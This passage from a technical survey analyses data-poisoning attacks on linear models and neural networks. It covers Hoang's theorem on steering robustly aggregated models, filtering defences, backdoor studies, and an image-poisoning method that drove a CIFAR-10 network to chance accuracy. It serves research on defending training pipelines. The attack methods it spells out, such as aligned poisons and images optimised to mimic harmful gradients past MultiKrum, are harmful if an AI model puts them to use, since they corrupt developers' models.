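| $10^9$ | 0.04% | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.0025% |

The theorem gives conditions under which the attack works, so a model that falls short of them is not necessarily safe.

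### The attack, and what it requires

To attack linear regression with the geometric median, the attacker draws feature vectors from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels each with the target model's prediction. At the target, these examples have no prediction error and so no gradient, as step 1 requires. The attacker does not need to see the honest data, and the poisoned features look normal. Limits on feature values, which block the single-poison attack on a plain average, do not stop this attack.

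Under the clipped mean, poisons with zero gradient do not cancel any of the honest gradients. To cancel them, the attacker must supply the negative of their sum, which requires knowing or estimating that sum.

The theorem is too broad for logistic regression with the clipped mean, because its proof relies on gradient inversion, which does not always hold there. An example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no gradient, so no poison can strongly reinforce an overconfident model. Suppose the features are Gaussian with variance 1, the target has length 10 and points in a direction unrelated to the honest labels, and Δ exceeds every honest gradient's length. The inner product of the gradient with the target then averages about 3.9 for honest examples and cannot be less than −0.28 for any poison, so the poisons would have to outnumber the honest examples 14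 to one to cancel them. The obstacle disappears if Δ is below 0.28 divided by the target's length.

Logistic regression with the geometric median does not have this problem, because an example whose features are all zero has zero gradient whatever its label or the model's parameters. Enough of these blank examples would keep the parameters at their starting values. However, a developer could easily remove them, and they would not stop a model with a constant term from training.

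### Where training ends

Hoang's theorem shows that training stays at the target, a stationary point, if it gets there. Training may not reach a stationary point, just as a ball can balance on a hilltop but will not roll there from somewhere else. Whether training reaches the target depends on how the attacker chooses the poisons.

In linear regression with the geometric median, ample data and Gaussian features of variance 1, poisons with ordinary-looking features hold the model in place at the target, but elsewhere their gradients scatter in random directions, as honest gradients do. There, each poison pulls towards the target about as strongly as each honest example pulls towards the true model, and the honest examples are in the majority. With noiseless labels, the true model is also stationary because every honest gradient there is zero, and training that starts away from the target generally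 ends at the true model. If the labels contain noise with standard deviation σ, training ends about $\sigma P/H$ from the true model. At one poison per 100 honest examples, this distance is 0.01σ in any dimension.

An attacker who knows roughly where the true model lies can do much more. Suppose every poison's feature vector points along the line from the true model to the target. Each poison then pulls along that line with its full strength of 1, compared with about $0.8/\sqrt{D}$ for an honest example. If the model is large enough for the poisons to outweigh the honest examples, they push the model until its position along the line matches the target's. With noiseless labels, the true model is still a stationary point, but the slightest displacement sends training away from it. Under the clipped mean, the true model is not a stationary point, because the honest gradients vanish there while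 the poisons keep pushing.

In a smaller model the honest pull eventually balances the poisons. With noisy labels, the balance comes at a distance $s$ from the true model, where

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}} = \frac{P}{H}\sqrt{\frac{\pi D}{2}}.$$

The right-hand side grows with $\sqrt{D}$, and once it reaches 1, no distance is large enough for the honest examples to outweigh the poisoned ones. For σ = 1 and one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, the formula gives these results. The true model's loss is 0.5.

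| Parameters | Distance from the true model | Loss added by the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| 6,000 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| More than about 6,400 | No limit | No limit |

Under this defence, a larger model can therefore do worse than a smaller one trained on the same poisoned data. The model with 4,000 parameters ends with a loss of about 1.35. A model that uses only 1,000 of the features ends with a lower loss, unless leaving out the other 3,000 raises its best possible loss from 0.5 to more than about 1.13.

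### When features are not isotropic

Real features rarely vary equally in every direction. For Gaussian features with unequal variances, the honest examples' resistance along a direction depends on that direction's share $q$ of the total variance. If no small group of directions dominates the variance, an attacker with aligned poisons needs about $0.8\sqrt{q}$ poisons per honest example to move the model as far as they want along that direction.

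An attacker would need eight poisons per 100 honest examples to succeed along a direction with 1% of the variance. With one per 100, the attacker can succeed along any direction with less than about 1/6,400 of the variance. Every dataset with more than 6,400 features has such a direction, because the shares of variance add up to 1. Uneven features therefore protect the directions that matter most for prediction but leave the weakest ones more exposed than the isotropic theorem suggests. An error along a weak direction adds less to the loss than an equal error along a strong one, though the attacker can compensate by choosing a more distant target.

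### Regression methods that resist poison in high dimensions

For linear regression with Gaussian features, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) gave a method whose error does not grow with the number of parameters, in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*. Hoang's later suggestion that defending a large model might be hopeless, whichever reasonable aggregation rule the developer uses, is therefore wrong in this setting.

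Their method starts from the product of each example's label and its feature vector. If the features are independent and have variance 1, these products average to the true parameter vector. The products are also the negative gradients at zero, so the method resembles gradient descent with filtering in place of the geometric median. It filters and averages the products, subtracts the resulting predictions from the labels, and repeats with the residuals. The final error is of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. No method can guarantee an error below order $\sigma\varepsilon$, even with unlimited data.

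Filtering succeeds here because it uses the lengths of the gradients, which the geometric median does not use. At a distance $s$ from the true model, the average honest gradient has length $s$, whatever the dimension. If there is one poison per 100 honest examples, the poisons can cancel this average only by adding about $100s^2$ to the variance along its direction. The honest gradients have a variance of $2s^2$ in that direction, so the filter can find the poisons. Clipping every gradient to a short length shrinks the useful part of each honest gradient along with the irrelevant part, and hides the difference between poisons and honest examples.

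The method needs about $D/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1.7 million parameters and 1% poison, that is roughly $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ examples, about a ninth of what Hoang's theorem requires. So on a dataset large enough for the theorem, the attacker can hold the geometric median at any target, but filtering would recover nearly the true model. With σ = 1, the error would be about 0.05, adding about 0.001 to the loss.

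Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) ran a similar comparison in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*. Like Hoang, they put a robust average inside gradient descent, but they used Lai and colleagues' method for finding the direction in which poison has shifted the mean. With 10% poison and 1,000 examples per parameter, their linear regression error stayed about the same as the number of parameters grew, while the errors of the other methods they tried rose. On a classification task with poisoned labels and features, ordinary logistic regression got almost every test example wrong in high dimensions. However, the poisons were not designed to evade the defence, and their features were far larger than those of the clean examples.

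#### What these methods assume

The 2018 guarantee depends on knowing the covariance of the honest features (their variances and correlations). If the developer doesn't know it, the method first estimates it from about $D^2/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled examples. For 1.7 million parameters and 1% poison, that is about $3 \times 10^{16}$ examples. In principle $D/\varepsilon^2$ would be enough, but Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart give evidence that no fast algorithm can match this. They show that algorithms which learn only from estimated averages over the data need about $D^2$ examples to get the error below order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Known methods for robust estimation in high dimensions worked this way.

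*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) improved both the error and the running time, reaching the optimal order $\sigma\varepsilon$ in time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. The algorithm groups the examples by label and estimates the average feature vector in a group, which points in the direction of the true parameter vector. The result assumes that the features are Gaussian with nearly equal variances in all directions, and that the attacker can only add examples, chosen without seeing the honest ones. This is a more realistic model of someone who uploads web pages than the 2018 model, in which the attacker inspects the whole dataset and replaces part of it.

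For features with unequal variances, the difficulty depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) explains that in directions where the features vary little, the true gradient is small even if the parameters are badly wrong, so the error that poison causes can swamp it. Some earlier versions of robust gradient descent therefore require $\varepsilon\kappa^2$ to be small, which at 1% poison means a κ below about 10. The paper's method requires only that $\varepsilon\kappa$ be small, so κ can approach 100.

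The table compares these methods for 1.7 million parameters, with 1% poisoned data and Gaussian features. The error is the typical difference between the fitted model's predictions and the true model's. All figures omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Knowledge of the features' covariance | Examples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | Known | $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.05σ |
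| The same, estimating the covariance first | Unknown | $3 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.05σ |
| Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues | Known, nearly equal variances | $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.01σ |
| Adil and colleagues | Unknown, κ below about 100 | $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ | $0.1\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$ |

Once $\varepsilon\kappa$ exceeds 1, Adil and colleagues know of no fast method that provably does much better than always predicting zero, unless it has at least about $\varepsilon^2D^2$ examples. Their lower bound suggests that part of this difficulty is unavoidable, but it applies only to a restricted class of algorithms. A developer with many uneven features and limited data may therefore have good reason to use fewer features, even with the best known defences.

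Logistic regression has weaker guarantees. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) leaves open whether any method can achieve an error below order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the wider family of models that includes logistic regression. The paper conjectures that the best achievable error does not depend on dimension.

The attacker's control over features also matters. Hoang estimates that attacks that change only labels are $\sqrt{D}$ times less harmful, because the poisons' gradients then point in random directions, as the other gradients do. TORRENT, a method with strong guarantees when only labels are corrupt, did badly when Prasad and colleagues tested it on data whose features were also corrupt.

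### Grouping examples by source

Hoang offers three informal extensions of the theorem. No proof or refutation of them seems to have appeared since.

One concerns a defence that averages the gradients from each source, such as a user or website, before applying the robust rule. H and P now count honest and hostile sources. If each honest source supplies $m$ examples, its average gradient is about $\sqrt{m}$ times better aligned with the right direction than a single example's. Hoang conjectures that arbitrary manipulation then requires D to be at least of order $mH^2/P^2$. With 100 honest sources per hostile one and 10,000 examples from each, the threshold rises from about $10^4$ parameters to $10^8$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hoang proved a bound on the alignment of such averages, but could not extend step 3 of the proof to them.

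Chen and colleagues proved that grouping can work well in distributed training. Their server divides the machines into batches, averages the gradients within each batch and takes the geometric median of the averages. If 1,000 machines hold 100,000 examples each and nine are hostile, the server can form 20 batches of five million examples, of which the hostile machines can spoil at most nine. In a model with a million parameters, the honest batches' averages point mostly in the right direction, so the median does too. Unlike Hoang's theorem, this guarantee covers where training ends. Training converges close to the true model, provided the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction.

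Grouping fails if the poison is scattered across batches. A million poisoned examples among 100 million could spoil a million batches. For most batches to be clean, there would have to be more than two million batches with fewer than 50 examples each, far too few for a model with a million parameters. The defence therefore depends on whether the attacker can pose as a large number of separate sources. Disagreement among honest sources also weakens the defence.

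### Regularisation

Developers often add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls the parameters towards zero. For training to settle at a target $\theta$, the robust gradient must then equal $-\lambda\theta$ instead of zero. Hoang expects the attack to work much as before on targets with norm well below $1/\lambda$, and to fail on targets with norm above $1/\lambda$.

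A penalty strong enough to keep the model from reaching distant targets would also keep it from learning a true parameter vector equally far from zero. Under the clipped mean with Δ = 1, 1.7 million parameters and one poison per 100 honest examples, the honest and poisoned gradients can each pull with a strength of at most about 0.01. If λ is 0.01, the model cannot settle beyond a distance of about 2 from zero, even if the true parameter vector is much longer.

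### Neural networks

For a neural network, Hoang conjectures that the threshold is of order $KH^2/P^2$, where K is the number of outputs in regression or classes in classification. An example's label can change its gradient only within a space of about K dimensions, so each honest gradient should be poorly aligned with the right direction if D is much larger than K. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, with 100 honest examples per poison, the conjectured threshold is about $5 \times 10^8$ parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hoang suggests on these grounds that models in highly adversarial settings should not exceed billions of parameters.

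The argument has two gaps. A poisoner may be unable to find an example with the required gradient, although Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi later did this well enough to ruin a network. The gradients are also unlikely to be isotropic, since their directions depend on the network's architecture and the training data. Hoang expects this to push the threshold higher. Filtering resists poisoning in linear regression, which also suggests that any such threshold would depend on the defence as well as on the size of the network.

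Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved a narrower result, that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a common type of network. The attacker needs only general information, such as the size of the training set and a limit on the size of the features. This attack also relies on random directions being nearly at right angles, because a poisoned example at nearly right angles to almost all the honest data meets little opposition from it. The attacker controls the model's output on inputs with the trigger, but not the whole parameter vector, and the proof does not cover defences that remove outliers.

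The fast filtering method in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* countered ten poisoning attacks in experiments on neural networks, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack. But its guarantee limits only the error in each step's average gradient. The paper acknowledges that an attack might stay within that limit at every step and achieve its aim over the course of training. Aligned poisons defeat the geometric median this way in a large linear model.

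## Experiments on whether a smaller model does better under the same poison

If large linear models are easy to steer, a developer might protect a model by training fewer parameters. Hoang tested this by training linear models of many sizes under the same attack, first on synthetic data and then on images.

Each synthetic run used 5,000 honest examples whose features were independent, with a variance of 1. Linear regression had 5,000 features and logistic regression had 1,000. The true weight of feature $i$ was $1/\sqrt{i}$, so the first feature had a weight of 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the 5,000th 0.014. A model with D parameters used only the first D features, which were the most informative. Hoang averaged the results over ten random honest datasets.

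The defences were the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean that discards the P most extreme values in each coordinate. Hoang avoided the geometric median because fast algorithms only approximate it, and an attacker can increase the approximation error by sending very distant vectors. If the algorithm had to reach a fixed precision, the attacker could slow it down instead.

The attacker sent gradients directly, so it did not have to supply data. At every step, each poisoned gradient was 1,000 times the vector from the current parameters to the true ones. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the poison pushed them away from their true values.

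In linear regression, the error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights, with the learned weight set to zero for every feature the model does not see. An untrained model, with all its weights at zero, has an error of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{5000}$, or about 9.09. In logistic regression, an untrained model gives each label a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69.

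### The U-shaped curves

Under poisoning, the error fell at first as the models grew, then rose, and eventually exceeded that of an untrained model. Hoang trained the models until they converged, with the aggregated gradient close to zero, so stopping too early does not explain the large models' poor performance.

Two poisoned examples among 5,002 did severe damage to linear regression with the trimmed mean. Under the earlier estimate for the geometric median, it would take about 90 to hold a 5,000-parameter model at any chosen target. The coordinate-wise median was more resistant, but less than 1% poison still badly harmed a logistic regression with 1,000 parameters. The best model size fell as the number of poisoned examples rose, and Hoang conjectures that it is closely related to the ratio H/P.

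With two poisons, $H^2/P^2$ is 6.25 million, more than a thousand times the size of the largest model tested. Hoang concludes that a model far smaller than $H^2/P^2$ is not necessarily safe. Hoang also suggests that arbitrary model manipulation may be possible under rules other than the two in the theorem. However, a large error under one attack does not show that an attacker could choose the model's final parameters.

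### Why discarding features can help

Every feature a model uses carries some signal, but it also adds a weight that the attacker can corrupt. Hoang calls the space open to the attacker the "attack surface", a term from computer security.

Suppose the attacker can push every weight 0.1 away from its true value. Using a feature then adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the error, while leaving out feature $i$ adds its squared true weight, which is $1/i$. The developer should therefore use only the first 100 features. If the attacker can push each weight by 0.2, only the first 25 are worth using.

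| Features used | Error from unused features | Total error, weights off by 0.1 | Total error, weights off by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.17 | 6.27 | 6.57 |
| 25 | 5.28 | 5.53 | 6.28 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 4.91 | 7.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.61 | 11.61 | 41.61 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 50 | 200 |

With weights off by 0.1, the total error exceeds the untrained model's 9.09 at about 715 features. In general, if the attacker can push each weight by δ, the best number of features is $1/\delta^2$. Hoang's conjecture about H/P would follow if $\delta^2$ were proportional to P/H. The best number also depends on how quickly the true weights shrink. If they fell as $1/i$, it would be 10 at δ = 0.1.

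The example assumes that the attacker can push each new weight as far as it pushes the existing ones. A defence might instead hold the total squared displacement to 1 however many weights there are, as filtering can when there is enough data. The error would then be 4.91 with 100 features, 2.61 with 1,000 and 1 with all 5,000, so the largest model would be best.

The developer also has to know which features matter. A feature picked at random reduces the error by only 9.09/5,000, or about 0.002, on average. If using it also adds 0.01 to the error, the developer does best to use no features.

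### Comparing the poisoned models with clean ones

Past the bottom of the U-shaped curve, a larger model does worse than a smaller one trained with the same poison, as in case D of the earlier table of invented losses.

The clean runs help show how much of the rise in error is due to poison. Without poison, linear regression with the trimmed mean had no error once the model used all 5,000 features. For ordinary least squares on the same clean data, the expected error is about 4.0 with 100 features and 2.0 with 1,000. The poison therefore reverses the order, since larger models do better without it.

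The logistic regressions overfitted even without poison, so the poison did not cause all of the rise there. The coordinate-wise median also left some error in clean runs, because the median of a set of gradients can differ from their mean.

### How two poisons can do so much

The trimmed mean is applied to one coordinate at a time. When a weight is off by 1, the poison's value is 1,000 and the rule discards it, but when the weight is off by only 0.002, the poison's value is 2. With a typical prediction error of 1, the largest of 5,000 clean values is about 7, so the rule keeps the poisons and discards two clean values instead. The poisons can therefore continue to influence any weight that is nearly correct.

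The small sample probably makes this worse. The features have a true variance of 1 in every direction, but in a sample of 5,000, their variance in the direction where they vary least is about 0.74 for 100 features, 0.31 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 4,000. This variance determines how strongly the honest examples pull the model back when it drifts in that direction. Two poisons that escape trimming push the model outwards with a strength of 2 × 1,000/5,000, or 0.4. With more than about 675 features, these poisons outweigh the honest examples in the directions of least variance until the poisons' values grow large enough for the rule to discard them.

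With 500,000 honest examples and the same poison rate, the smallest variance for 4,000 features would be about 0.83, and the honest examples' pull would be stronger than the poisons' push. Hoang's linear models had up to one parameter per honest example, so with ample data the U-shape may appear only at much larger model sizes, or not at all.

This attack would also be easier to stop with a defence that looked at whole gradients. When the model uses all 5,000 features, a typical honest gradient is about 71 times as long as the model's distance from the truth, while a poisoned one is 1,000 times that distance. Removing the longest gradients would stop the attack, though an attacker who expected that could send shorter ones.

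### Handwritten digits and clothing

Hoang repeated the test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Each has 60,000 training images in ten classes. Hoang varied the model's size by changing the number of random features computed from each image's 784 pixels. Each feature was a random weighted sum of the pixels, passed through the S-shaped function σ. The classifier learned ten weights per feature, one for each class.

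Training used the trimmed mean on batches of 1,000 images. The attacker again sent gradients directly, this time choosing ones that raised the loss. In the setting with 60 poisons, each batch contained one, and no setting exceeded 1% poison. As the number of parameters grew, the loss on held-out images again fell and then rose, and the largest models did very badly.

These features had no order of importance, so the benefit of a smaller model did not depend on knowing which ones to keep. Each added random feature helps less than the one before, because it largely repeats information in the earlier ones.

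Hoang measured cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A classifier that gives the right class a probability of $e^{-100}$ on 3% of images, and is right and certain on the rest, has a cross-entropy of 3. Giving all ten classes equal probability yields a better cross-entropy of 2.3, even though the first classifier is right 97% of the time. The curves therefore do not show how much accuracy the large models lost.

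### Sending gradients instead of data

A real poisoner has to choose examples before training starts. In linear regression, a fixed example can push the parameters only along the line of its feature vector, and it stops pushing once the model fits it. Hoang's attacker has to know the true parameters and recalculates the push at every step. The push is always directly away from the true parameters, and it grows as the model gets further from them.

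For the image classifiers, some of these gradients may be impossible to produce from data. Every random feature lies between 0 and 1, so a single image's gradient has the same sign for all the weights of a given class, and no entry is larger than 1. An attacker who sends gradients directly can ignore both limits.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that the freedom to send any gradient can make an attack more harmful. They studied how much a trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. The less it changes, the better the model's performance on training data predicts its performance on new data. Suppose $P$ machines are hostile and $H$ are honest. For convex losses and a near-optimal aggregation rule, hostile machines that can only poison their data add an amount of order $P/H$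 to this sensitivity. If at least a third of the machines are hostile and they can send any gradient, they add at least order $\sqrt{P/(H-P)}$. With 40 hostile machines out of 100, these expressions equal 0.67 and 1.41.

For smaller hostile shares, Boudou and colleagues give only an upper bound on the harm from arbitrary gradients. Their result is therefore a reason to expect less damage from real data in Hoang's setting, but it can't be used to estimate how much less.

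### When larger models do better

Hoang's synthetic models never had more parameters than honest examples. Once parameters outnumber examples, adding more can make the error of an ordinary regression fall again, a pattern known as double descent. In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) looked for this pattern in simulations with 50 training examples and up to thousands of features, 20 of which mattered. Werner corrupted 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples by adding 100 either to their labels or to a tenth of their features. Very large models predicted clean test data well, and better than several robust regression methods.

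These models used no defence. Among all the weight vectors that fit every training example exactly, corrupted ones included, they took the shortest. With more features to share the work, a much shorter vector can absorb the same corruption. If five of the 50 labels are off by 100 and the features are independent, the expected increase in squared error is:

| Features | Error added by the corrupted labels |
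|---|---|
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 690 |
| 100 | 1,020 |
| 3,000 | 17 |

Near 50 features, where the model has just enough freedom to fit every example, the error is far higher than any of these.

The corruption therefore does less harm at 3,000 features than at five, but the clean examples also help less. With independent features, the largest model recovers on average only 50/3,000 of each true weight, or 1.7%, and predicts close to zero for every input. Werner also tried features that share a common component, which a large model can learn from few examples. In both settings, Werner fixed the corruption in advance and did not adapt it to the model. Without a defence, an attacker who could choose both the features and the label of one example could still steer a model of any size.

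A larger model can also help a robust rule when the honest machines in distributed training hold different kinds of data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows that a network large enough to fit every honest machine's data has a setting of its weights at which all the honest gradients are zero. As training approaches that setting, the honest gradients become more alike and hostile ones stand out. The paper proves that training can then reach the optimum if the share of hostile machines is small enough.

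In the paper's experiments on MNIST, wider networks reached a lower training loss despite the hostile machines. The disagreement constant $B^2$ also fell as the networks grew, so robust training could tolerate a larger share of hostile machines. But the comparison used training loss, so it does not show that the wider networks did better on new images.

### Wrong labels and random gradients in image networks

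In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied label errors that did not come from an attacker. They changed some of the training labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, either at random or in ways that depended on the class, and trained neural networks of different widths. With enough wrong labels, test loss followed a U-shaped curve as width increased, and was lowest at intermediate widths.

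The loss rose again at large widths only with far more bad data than in Hoang's experiments. This happened with 20% wrong labels in some settings, and with 30% class-dependent errors on the full CIFAR-10 training set. More training data weakened the effect. With 60% of labels wrong, Xue and colleagues saw it when they used a twentieth of the data, but not when they used half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.

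In their theory, which covers a linear network with a random first layer, the rise comes from variance. Wider networks fit the noise in more detail, so their predictions depend more on which labels are wrong. The added loss is proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of examples per input dimension, and it levels off as the network widens. Hoang's attacker coordinates the poisons, so their effect need not level off.

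Stronger regularisation and two training methods designed for wrong labels made the effect more pronounced, because they helped intermediate networks more than the widest ones. One of the two methods, ELR, produced the U-shape on the full CIFAR-10 set with 40% random label errors. Under heavy noise, randomly removing some of the trainable weights lowered the test loss, and the best networks were wide but sparse. A developer may therefore be able to limit the number of parameters without making the network narrow.

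*LEGATO*, a 2021 paper on distributed training, compared image networks with two and eight convolutional layers. Four of the 25 machines were attackers that sent random gradients with a standard deviation of 20 in every coordinate. The deeper network lost more accuracy, both with plain averaging and with the paper's own defence. However, the length of such a gradient grows with $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of parameters, so the larger network also faced a stronger attack.

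### Smaller models and backdoors

Small image models were harder to backdoor in several tests. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked models that learn to match images with captions. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters, worked in some runs with five million, and worked every time with 30 million. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of backdoor attacks on image classifiers, also found that models with more capacity were more vulnerable.

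*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why a smaller model might do better. It defines a model class's memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of unusual inputs to which it can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly. The kind of backdoor attack the paper studies is possible if and only if this capacity is above zero for inputs containing the attacker's trigger.

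These results concern whether poisoning plants a backdoor, not whether it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which studied models trained across many users' devices, smaller models resisted the backdoor better but did worse at their main task. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) found a similar drawback when it restricted networks through regularisation without changing their size. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stronger regularisation made backdoors less successful but always reduced performance on the test set.

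## Ruining a neural network's accuracy with one per cent poison

Hoang's simulated attacker sent gradients directly. An attacker who can only supply training examples may be weaker, depending on the model. For linear and logistic regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the two kinds of attack are equivalent, so poisoned data can eventually do whatever a steady gradient attack can.

### Turning a gradient attack into data

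In the system that their proof covers, a penalty ties each user's personal model, fitted to that user's own data, to the shared model. If the penalty is half the squared distance between the two, each user's contribution to the shared model's gradient is the shared parameters minus the personal ones. A user's data therefore affect the shared model only through the personal model. The attack takes three steps:

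1. Find the gradient that would hold the shared model at the attacker's target.
2. Work out which personal model would contribute that gradient.
3. Submit enough examples, labelled with that model's answers, for training to produce it.

Suppose each model has one parameter. Three honest users have enough data to keep their personal models at about 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker wants to move the shared model to 10. At 10, the honest users' gradients are 9, 8 and 7, so the attacker must contribute −24 to cancel them, which requires a personal model at 34. The shared model then settles at the average of 1, 2, 3 and 34, which is 10.

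Step 3 requires that enough data can determine a personal model, which Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for linear and logistic regression. The theorem gives no upper limit on how much data the attacker may need. In a test on MNIST digits, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and 2,000 poisoned images were enough to make a linear classifier label each digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. Those images had pixel values outside the valid range. An attack with valid images worked equally well but needed far more of them.

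The squared penalty made the system easy to attack because a user's pull on the shared model grew with the user's distance from it. Penalizing the unsquared distance caps each user's pull, and even an attacker who sent gradients directly failed against this version.

### Why the proof does not cover neural networks

Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the parameter vector but not the network's outputs. So no set of examples can single out one parameter vector, and step 3 fails. The theory still applies if the developer freezes every layer except the last, because training the last layer alone is a linear problem. The attacker would then need inputs that produce chosen values inside the network.

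A poisoner also has too few numbers to adjust. In linear regression, an example has one feature for every parameter, so a single poison could produce any gradient. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has only 3,072 numbers, for the red, green and blue at each pixel. The main network that Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi attacked has 1.6 million parameters, or about 520 for every number in the image, so a single image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible gradients. However, an image can still serve the attacker if its gradient pushes the model far enough in a harmful direction, even without exactly matching the intended gradient.

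### Searching for harmful images

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi adapted a method from privacy research to find such images. In the original method, an eavesdropper reconstructs someone's training images from the gradients those images produced. The eavesdropper knows that a matching image exists, but a poisoner starts with an invented gradient, and there may be no image that produces a gradient close to it.

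At each training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient for the current model. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images, little by little, until the images' gradient resembles the harmful one. They tried imitating three kinds of gradient attack:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses the average gradient, so that training increases the loss.
- **Orthogonal gradient** turns the average at right angles to the honest one, so that training stalls.
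- **Little is Enough** is the small shift in every coordinate that Baruch and colleagues used.

The main experiments trained a small convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs fall into ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. Poison made up between 1% and 48% of every batch, and each setting had four runs.

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi trained the network with either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps in proportion to the gradient, or Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. They combined SGD with either a plain average or MultiKrum, and Adam with a plain average only. The table shows the results for Little is Enough. Percentages are the best accuracy on validation images, and the MultiKrum setting is designed to tolerate 10% poison.

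| Training method | Attacker sends gradients | Attacker sends valid images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, plain average | 10.2% at 1% poison | Three of four runs diverged at 1% poison |
| SGD, MultiKrum | 41.7% at 1% poison, 15.0% at 5% | Accuracy fell drastically at 5% poison |
| Adam, plain average | 10.2% at 1% poison | 66.3% at 1% poison, 62.1% at 20% |

With Adam and no poison, the network reached 67.1% accuracy. The SGD runs that diverged fell to chance level. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe this as the first time poisoned data had made a neural network useless at its ordinary task.

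Images that imitated the other two attacks slowed SGD only slightly at 1% poison. To reverse a plain average at that rate, the poison's gradient must point the opposite way and be more than 99 times as long as the average honest gradient. Valid images may not be able to produce such a gradient.

Little is Enough also got past MultiKrum. At 5% poison, the rule accepted 91% of the images made for this attack but only 0.02% of those made for gradient ascent. However, some attacks did little harm even when the rule accepted most of their images.

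Under Adam, the poison mostly slowed training. At 20% poison, the network took 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with four without poison. With images imitating gradient ascent, it reached its best accuracy, 61.2%, on the 34th pass. A developer paying for computing time would notice the delay, even though the final model still works.

An attacker who sent gradients directly still reduced the Adam-trained network's accuracy to chance, so Adam's rescaling does not explain this resistance by itself. The poisoned images apparently could not imitate those gradients closely enough. They did succeed against another model trained with Adam, a small vision transformer, which is a newer design. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi found that images imitating gradient ascent or the orthogonal gradient ruined that model at high poison rates.

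### Valid images and unrestricted inputs

A valid image, with every pixel value in the permitted range, can still look like noise, so someone checking the data might notice it. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi therefore compared valid images with poisons whose pixels could take any value and with poisons that had to stay very close to a real photograph.

The poison did less damage when its inputs were more tightly restricted. Unrestricted inputs did the most harm, but a simple check on pixel values would catch them. Inputs close to real photographs would be the hardest to spot and did the least harm. The developer could also limit the damage by keeping the version of the model that scored best on validation images instead of the final one.

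### New poison at every step

This attacker has much more access than someone who posts images on the web. The attacker sees the model's current weights at every step, knows the optimiser and the aggregation rule, and makes new poison to suit them. The attacker doesn't see the honest images in the batch, but estimates their gradients from a separate set of similar images.

In federated learning, a server repeatedly sends the current model to users, who train it on their own data. A participant might therefore have this kind of access, but someone whose images a developer downloads before training would not.

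The 1% figure also understates how much poison the attacker supplies. An ordinary training set contains the same images on every pass, but here the poison changes each time. Over 50 passes at a rate of 1%, the attacker would make about one poisoned image for every two clean ones. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi leave open how well the attack would work if the attacker could make new poison only a few times.

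### Poison fixed before training

Attackers who must choose all their poison in advance have done much less damage to neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who knows the clean training data, the network's design and the training procedure. The attacker adds poison once, and the developer trains a network from scratch on the combined data.

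This attacker has to predict how the poison will affect training. Lu and colleagues treated the problem as a game between two networks, one that altered training images and one that learned to classify them. They trained the first network to increase the classifier's loss on separate validation images, accounting for how the classifier would change in response to the altered images. The altered images kept their correct labels, and those aimed at neural networks looked much like the originals.

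The paper measures poison as a percentage of the clean data, so its 3% is a poison rate of 2.9%. At that rate, the attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from 94.95% to 89.41% on CIFAR-10. Changing the labels of the same number of images reduced accuracy by only 0.16 points. On MNIST, a convolutional network's accuracy fell by 1.11 points.

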